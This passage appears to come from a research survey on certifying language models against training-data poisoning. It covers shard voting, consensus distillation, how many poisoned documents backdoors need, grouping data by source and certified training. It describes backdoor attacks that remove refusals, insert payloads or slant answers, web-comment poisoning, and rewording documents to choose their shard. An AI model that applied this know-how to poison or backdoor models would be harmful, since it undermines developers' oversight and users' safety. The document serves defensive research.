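With no fine-tuning at all, 500 copies of the base model would cast identical votes under greedy decoding. Every answer would have a radius of 250, and none of that robustness would come from fine-tuning data. In the tool-calling experiment, the median radius was 163 when Ghitu and Wicker trained the last three layers and 249 when they trained all of them. So the radius falls and then rises as the models learn more. A radius near the maximum can mean that the models learned the same thing from their 500 shards or that they learned almost nothing.

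The base chose the correct tool for 40% of requests and the fully trained ensemble for 67%, so the ensemble must have changed the base's choice on at least 27% of requests and may have repeated it on as many as 73%. A median of 249 means only that the more robust half of the requests reached at least 249, and the ensemble could have repeated the base's choice on all of those.

It would help to report the radius separately for requests where the ensemble and the base model without fine-tuning choose different tools. A large radius there must reflect the fine-tuning data. A more direct test would start from a base model with a known backdoor, fine-tune a separate copy on each of 500 clean shards, and count the votes for the payload on triggered prompts. Repeating this with 50, 100 and 1,000 examples per shard would show how much clean data it takes to stop the voters from failing together.

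### Distilling from several teachers

A model can also pass a trait to another model that shares its starting point through training data that shows no sign of the trait, which is called subliminal learning. For example, a model with a hidden preference for pandas can pass it on through lists of numbers. Filtering the data for mentions of pandas doesn't help, because the lists don't mention them.

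In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) try to block such traits with several data sources. They fine-tune one teacher on each source, combine the teachers' next-token probabilities to write new training answers, and train a fresh student on those answers. The teachers and the student all start from the same base model.

One of their rules keeps only changes from the base that all the teachers share. Write π₀(v) for the base's probability of token v and Δᵢ(v) for the amount by which teacher i raised or lowered it. Before rescaling, the token's score is

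- π₀(v) + the smallest Δᵢ(v), if every teacher raised the probability
- π₀(v) + the Δᵢ(v) closest to zero, if every teacher lowered it
- π₀(v), otherwise

In the subliminal test, one source carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles, and both taught the student to end its answers with a joke. The student named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model, and it still added the joke to 86% of answers. This is an experimental result without a certificate, but it allows for an attacker who corrupts everything in one source, which certificates based on counting examples do not.

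The rule can't remove a backdoor from the base model. Suppose that after a trigger the base gives the payload's first token a probability of 95%, and two teachers give it 94% and 96%. The teachers moved in opposite directions from the base, so the rule restores 95%. Narang and colleagues recommend this rule only where the base is an acceptable fallback. Their definition of an unwanted effect has the same limit. It counts the sources that made a behaviour more common than in the base, so it can miss a behaviour the base already had.

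The medical test varied how many of the four teachers shared a fault. A token scored highly only if three teachers supported it. With one badly trained teacher, 1 of 80 medical answers was bad. With two it was 13, and with three it was 36. When the rule required all four teachers to agree, the student gave bad answers at most 5% of the time, even with three bad teachers. But no voting threshold helps if all four teachers inherit the same fault.

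### Trusted or separate bases

The developer can state openly that the base model is trusted, as Levine and Feizi did, and train it on vetted text. Vetting the text is hard for a general assistant. Hu and colleagues found that 2,500 poisoned documents, one part in 200,000 of the pretraining text, left a backdoor that still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The documents looked like ordinary technical writing, so a filter would have to catch nearly all of them without an obvious sign to look for. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Openly licensed text still needs vetting, since anyone can release poisoned text under an open licence.

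Another remedy is to partition the pretraining data too, and train each shard model from random weights. One certificate then covers both stages, but each model sees so little text that it loses much of its ability. A compromise is to pretrain G bases on separate parts of the data and build S/G shard models on each. An attacker who changes b pretraining documents and r fine-tuning examples controls at most bS/G + r models. By the same counting as in the majority-vote theorem, an answer c that wins ties is safe from a rival c′ if

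n(c) − n(c′) ≥ 2 × (bS/G + r)

With 500 shard models, five bases and a unanimous vote, the certificate covers two pretraining documents together with 50 changes to the fine-tuning data. Two documents is a tiny budget, but a base counts as controlled once a single poisoned document reaches it, so the certificate also covers any amount of poison that reaches only two of the five bases. With a single base, one document could control all 500 models, so no lead would be large enough to certify the result against pretraining poison.

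Instead of pretraining five bases, the developer could take them from five companies. The benefit depends on how independent the bases are. If each base has a 2% chance of containing the backdoor, and these chances are independent, the chance that three or more of the five contain it is about 1 in 13,000. But if half of that 2% risk comes from web pages that all five companies train on, the chance that every base contains the backdoor is about 1%, more than 100 times as high.

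There are reasons to expect such dependence. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments did not need to know the model's design, its vocabulary or the rest of its data, so the same documents could poison the models of any company that collected them. Companies also build on one another's models, so two products with different names can share a base. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor's Composer 2, which starts from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Models' errors also overlap. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them.

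Some evidence points in the other direction. Lai and colleagues used an outside service to feed advertising to models during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B learned the advertised preference, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement. But both models learned to send users' questions to the attacker's server, so whether they failed independently depended on the payload. All of this evidence is indirect. A developer choosing base models would want to know how many training documents they share and how often they make the same mistake on the same prompt.

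### Agreement against independence

A common base makes the models agree, which a vote needs, but it also makes them fail together. Both effects matter for Kalai and colleagues' method, which abstains if the safe models overlap too little and can't produce a safe answer if all the models are unsafe on a prompt.

Separate pretraining makes the second problem much worse for long answers. The higher estimate of the overlap between Vyas and colleagues' two models is 0.85 per token. If the overlap shrank by that factor with each token, it would be about 4% after 20 tokens. Models from different companies will probably overlap less, because their fine-tuning differs too. Their vocabularies also differ, which makes it awkward to vote on each token.

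Using independently pretrained models is much more practical for short decisions than for free text. Models from five companies can agree on whether to refuse a request or which of ten tools to call, even if they would never write the same paragraph. A developer could have them vote on the decision and have a single model write the text, although a backdoor in that model could still affect the wording.

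### The four test backdoors

If the nonsense backdoor comes from a shared base and the shard models sample random fragments, their votes scatter and the radius is close to zero, so a filter on the radius would catch it. Consensus sampling rejects gibberish when only a few models are poisoned, but here it accepts the gibberish because models with the same collapsed distribution give one another's outputs similar probabilities. Checking perplexity with a model from a different base would still detect the gibberish.

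Voting fails most clearly against backdoors that remove refusals. If every shard model inherits such a backdoor, they can all vote to comply. Safety training may not prevent this. Hu and colleagues included about 15,000 safety examples and 9,400 safety preference pairs in their clean training, and their backdoor survived, although its payload was a command rather than a harmful answer. Using base models from different companies helps most here, because the models only have to agree on whether to refuse.

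Whether a wrong detail can persist from pretraining is less certain. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and leave open whether a flaw that the model adapts to each program would last as well. But later training stages can spread such flaws. In a variant of the advertising test, Lai and colleagues found that the rate of insecure code in Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 6% to 72% during reinforcement learning, while an unpoisoned model stayed at 2%.

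The advertising test produced a slant, raising mentions of one 3D-printer brand from 7% to 68% on questions that were not in the training data. If all the shard models inherit such a preference, the median warmth score shifts by the full amount of the bias. Their scores would also be close together, so the certified range around the biased median would be narrow.

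## What guarantees against realistic amounts of poison cost

The cost of extending a vote certificate to pretraining depends mainly on how many poisoned documents it has to cover.

### How many documents an attack needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models impractical to attack. To test this, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The standard amount was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. At every model size, the gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

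Fine-tuning gave similar results. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones it took to remove refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At every dataset size, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switches its answer to German. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than dataset size. Dividing it by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

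Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but the number needed varies a lot. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a fine-tuning attack on refusals began to work at about 50 poisoned examples for models of one to eight billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and the attack failed with 750 even when they made up 49% of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples.

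Pretraining attacks on agents seem to need far more poison. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger and cut the poison from about 500,000 documents to 50,000, the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 0.8%. The way the attacker writes the poison also matters. When the trigger was a company name in a file path, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts if the poisoned documents stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, but on 3.2% if the same amount of poison was written as chat transcripts.

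We also don't know how often such backdoors last. When Souly and colleagues took a model with the German backdoor and fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival, without using a trigger. The poison shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's choices by 19 percentage points, but less than three points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. Larger models lost more of this effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor they studied worked better in larger models.

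The smallest number of poisoned documents known to work for one simple payload in pretraining is 250. That is a reasonable minimum for a certificate to cover, but an attacker who can publish 250 documents can probably publish more.

### The price in pretraining

If 250 inserted documents land in 250 different shards, even a vote that would otherwise be unanimous needs 501 shards to keep its result, so that 251 clean models can outvote the 250 poisoned ones. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 501 shards leaves about 520 million per shard. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of GPT-2.

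The obstacle is lost quality, not computing power. Together, the 501 models have 13 billion parameters, so running them all takes about as much computation as running one 13-billion-parameter model. Training them takes far less computation than training one model of that size, because each token passes through only one small model.

Wang and Feizi measured this loss on their reduced version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5% of images correctly, a vote among three shard models 35.9%, and a vote among 16 shard models 18.3%. A model trained on a sixteenth of the data scored 10.9% by itself, so the vote recovered only part of the accuracy lost by splitting the data. They suggest training one such model first. If it is much too weak, the vote probably will be too.

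Unanimity is also optimistic. The table shows what the same certificate requires when some clean models vote for a rival answer.

| Clean vote | Shards needed | Tokens per shard | Parameters per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous | 501 | 519 million | 26 million |
| 80% to 20% | 835 | 311 million | 16 million |
| 60% to 40% | 2,505 | 104 million | 5 million |

Weaker models tend to disagree more, which calls for more shards and makes each model weaker still.

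The near-constant number of poisoned documents an attacker needs has one advantage for the defender. Against a fixed number of documents, 501 shards are enough for a dataset of any size, and more data allows larger shard models. Ten trillion tokens would be enough to train 501 models with a billion parameters each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage of the data, the number of shards would have to grow with the dataset. Differential privacy doesn't require shards, but covering 250 examples would take an ε of about 0.009.

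The certificate is probably very cautious, because it assumes that one poisoned document can control a model. If 26-million-parameter models resist 100 poisoned documents, as the larger models did, an attacker would need more than 100 in each of 251 shards, or over 25,000 in total. This is a guess based on one payload, and nobody has tested it on models this small.

The guarantee needs fewer shards if the developer keeps the hash key secret. The theorem covers an attacker who can choose which shard each document lands in, by rewording the document until its hash fits. Without the key, the attacker can't do this, so the documents land at random and some share a shard. About 420 shards would then be enough, with less than one chance in 10,000 that 250 poisoned documents reach half of them.

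The theorem also requires the developer to prepare each shard separately. If a program removes duplicates across the whole dataset, an attacker could add a copy of a clean document to one shard and cause the program to delete the original from another, so one insertion would change two shards. If the developer builds a tokenizer from all the data, one insertion could change the tokenizer and therefore every shard.

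### The price in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning many models takes little compute if the developer trusts the shared base model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 adapters for tool calling, each on 100 examples, in under two hours on one GPU.

Here the extra computation comes when the system answers. The base model alone took 0.3 seconds per request, and the 500 models took 150 seconds when they ran one after another. Running them in parallel would bring the wait back to 0.3 seconds, but every request would still take about 500 times as much computation. Training only the last three layers made answers up to 5.9 times faster but made the ensemble less accurate. The speedup is presumably because the other layers are identical in all 500 models and have to run only once.

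A guarantee against fewer inserted examples requires fewer models. A unanimous vote that withstands 90 inserted examples, the top of the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo, requires 181 shards. Splitting the 50,000 tool-calling examples this way would put about 276 in each shard. Withstanding 750 inserted examples, which were still too few in *SilentCall*, would require 1,501 shards of about 33 examples each.

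### Grouping data by source

A developer can guarantee against many more poisoned documents by putting everything from one source into the same shard, which means hashing the website's name instead of the document's text. An attacker who controls b websites can then change at most b shards, no matter how many pages they publish. The majority-vote theorem still applies, with the attacker's budget counted in sources instead of documents.

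With 21 shards, poison from ten sources cannot overturn a unanimous vote, no matter how much poison there is. Each shard of the 260-billion-token dataset would hold about 12 billion tokens, enough to train a model with 620 million parameters. An attacker could edit any number of Wikipedia articles and still poison only one shard.

The assumption that one attacker controls few sources is hard to defend for the open web. Anyone can buy domains, and eleven would be enough to defeat the 21-shard vote. Websites also copy from one another, so a poisoned page may end up in several shards.

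An attacker may not need to own any websites. Graf and colleagues studied an attack that automatically posts poisoned comments across the web. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into saved copies of those pages and ran the copies through a standard data-cleaning process. About 72% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Those documents could come from 250 unrelated websites and reach all 21 shards.

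Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately. A developer who wanted to keep them could put all comments in their own shard, so that any number of poisoned comments would count as one source. This would work only if the software reliably separated comments from the rest of the page. WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comments, which should make most comments easier to recognise.

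Grouping by source is more promising for fine-tuning, because a company usually knows which contractor or customer supplied each example. If each shard held only one contractor's data, a dishonest contractor could control only one vote. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation groups data by date instead, and its guarantee depends on how early an attack starts and how long it lasts, rather than on how many examples it changes.

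### Certifying the training computation

If a developer could prove that each model withstands several poisoned documents, the vote would need fewer shards. Suppose it takes at least ten documents to change a model's vote. Then 250 documents can change at most 25 votes, so 51 shards are enough, each with enough data to train a model of 255 million parameters. If it takes at least 100 documents, five shards are enough, and each model can have 2.6 billion parameters.

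Mohgaonkar and colleagues count votes in this way, but only against changed labels. A more general approach follows the training computation itself. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute a range for every weight that contains every value the attacker could cause:

1. Before training, the top and bottom of each range are both equal to the starting weight.
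2. For each batch, the program computes how large or small each example's gradient could be for any weights within the current ranges.
3. It assumes that up to n examples in the batch are poisoned and works out the furthest they could push each weight. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer has to clip the gradients, or there is no limit.
4. The program widens the ranges to include those changes and moves on to the next batch.
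5. After training, it checks whether any weights within the final ranges would give a different answer.

The method needs only one model and typically takes less than twice the usual training time. But the ranges grow quickly, because the proof assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially as a network gets deeper. They are looser when there are many classes, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

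So far, the method works on small networks. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a small network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. Half of each 6,000-image batch came from a class that might be poisoned. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. On handwritten digits with changed labels, the method never did better than Deep Partition Aggregation, although the latter needed 3,000 models for its vote.

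The budget n also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. If the 250 documents never shared a batch, n = 1 would cover them, but the proof would have to allow for a poisoned document in every batch of a long training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to differential privacy and the removal of training examples.

### Distilling certified answers into one model

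Distillation could avoid running hundreds of models for every user query. The ensemble answers a fixed list of training prompts, and users talk only to a student model trained on those answers.

If every training answer has a radius of at least r, an attack within r changes none of the answers, so the student's training data is the same with or without the poison. If the student's training is also deterministic and starts from a clean model, the student's final weights are the same too. The guarantee then covers every prompt, including those with triggers nobody has thought of. A vote on the user's prompt cannot provide that guarantee in advance.

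This proof fails if even one answer is weak. For 3.7% of prompts, even the best vote in Ghitu and Wicker's safety training failed to certify the first token against five changes. At that rate, about 370 of 10,000 training prompts would fail on the first token alone.

Discarding the weak answers doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can influence which ones the developer discards. Suppose the developer keeps an answer if its radius is at least t. An attack with r changes can raise or lower a radius by up to r, so the decision is safe only if the radius is at least t + r or less than t − r. If t is 100 and r is 50, the attack could change whether a prompt with a radius from 50 to 149 is in the new model's training data. A change to one such prompt might alter the new model's answer to any prompt.

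A safe filter can't depend on the untrusted data at all. For example, a person could choose the prompts in advance, or a model trained only on vetted text could. If a few weak answers remain, the developer could prove a limit on how many of them a single attack can change. That would leave a smaller poisoning problem for the student model, which would need a separate certificate that counts each changed answer as two changes.

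For now, distillation with a proof is plausible only for short outputs on which the models nearly always agree, such as a tool name or a decision to refuse. For longer answers, the ensemble seldom certifies more than the opening, so the attacker could still change the rest of the text the student learns from.

### A trial with 10% of the data poisoned

Voting can weaken an attack even when no certificate applies, as it did in Ghitu and Wicker's test of the slant backdoor with about 10% of the preference data poisoned. When the attack on OLMo-1B targeted Tesla, the trigger raised the rate of Tesla mentions by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and by 5.7 points in an ensemble of 20.

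Shorter training may explain part of the drop, because each shard model trained for only 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. At 80 examples per step, the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and each shard model about 2,000. Even 2,000 is far more than the 50 to 90 that were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but preference training is a different method, and a model may need many more steps to learn this payload that way.

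Part of the drop may occur because voting on randomly sampled tokens favors the more probable word. Suppose that at some point in an answer, all 20 models give "Tesla" a probability of 30% and another word 70%. A single model writes "Tesla" 30% of the time, but "Tesla" wins a vote among 20 sampled tokens less than 2% of the time, even though every model is equally biased. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. When Ghitu and Wicker lowered it from 0.8 to 0.25, the single model's increase in mentions fell from 48.9 to 34.2 points without any voting.

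Two measurements would separate these explanations. The first is the rate of mentions for each shard model by itself. If it were already near 6 points, the vote would have added little. The second is the rate for a single model trained on all the poisoned data for only 250 steps. Training the shard models for longer would also be a useful test, because a developer might do that to improve their answers, and the backdoor could return.

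Wang and Feizi's work on images offers another explanation. They found that an attack often becomes less effective when the dataset shrinks, even if the percentage of poison stays the same, because the model has too few poisoned examples to learn a general rule. With a single black pixel as the trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, a vote among 16 models cut the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 0.35%. But this protection depends on the trigger being hard to learn. With a black square of 16 by 16 pixels and the same number of poisoned images, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time against a single model and 99.0% against the vote.
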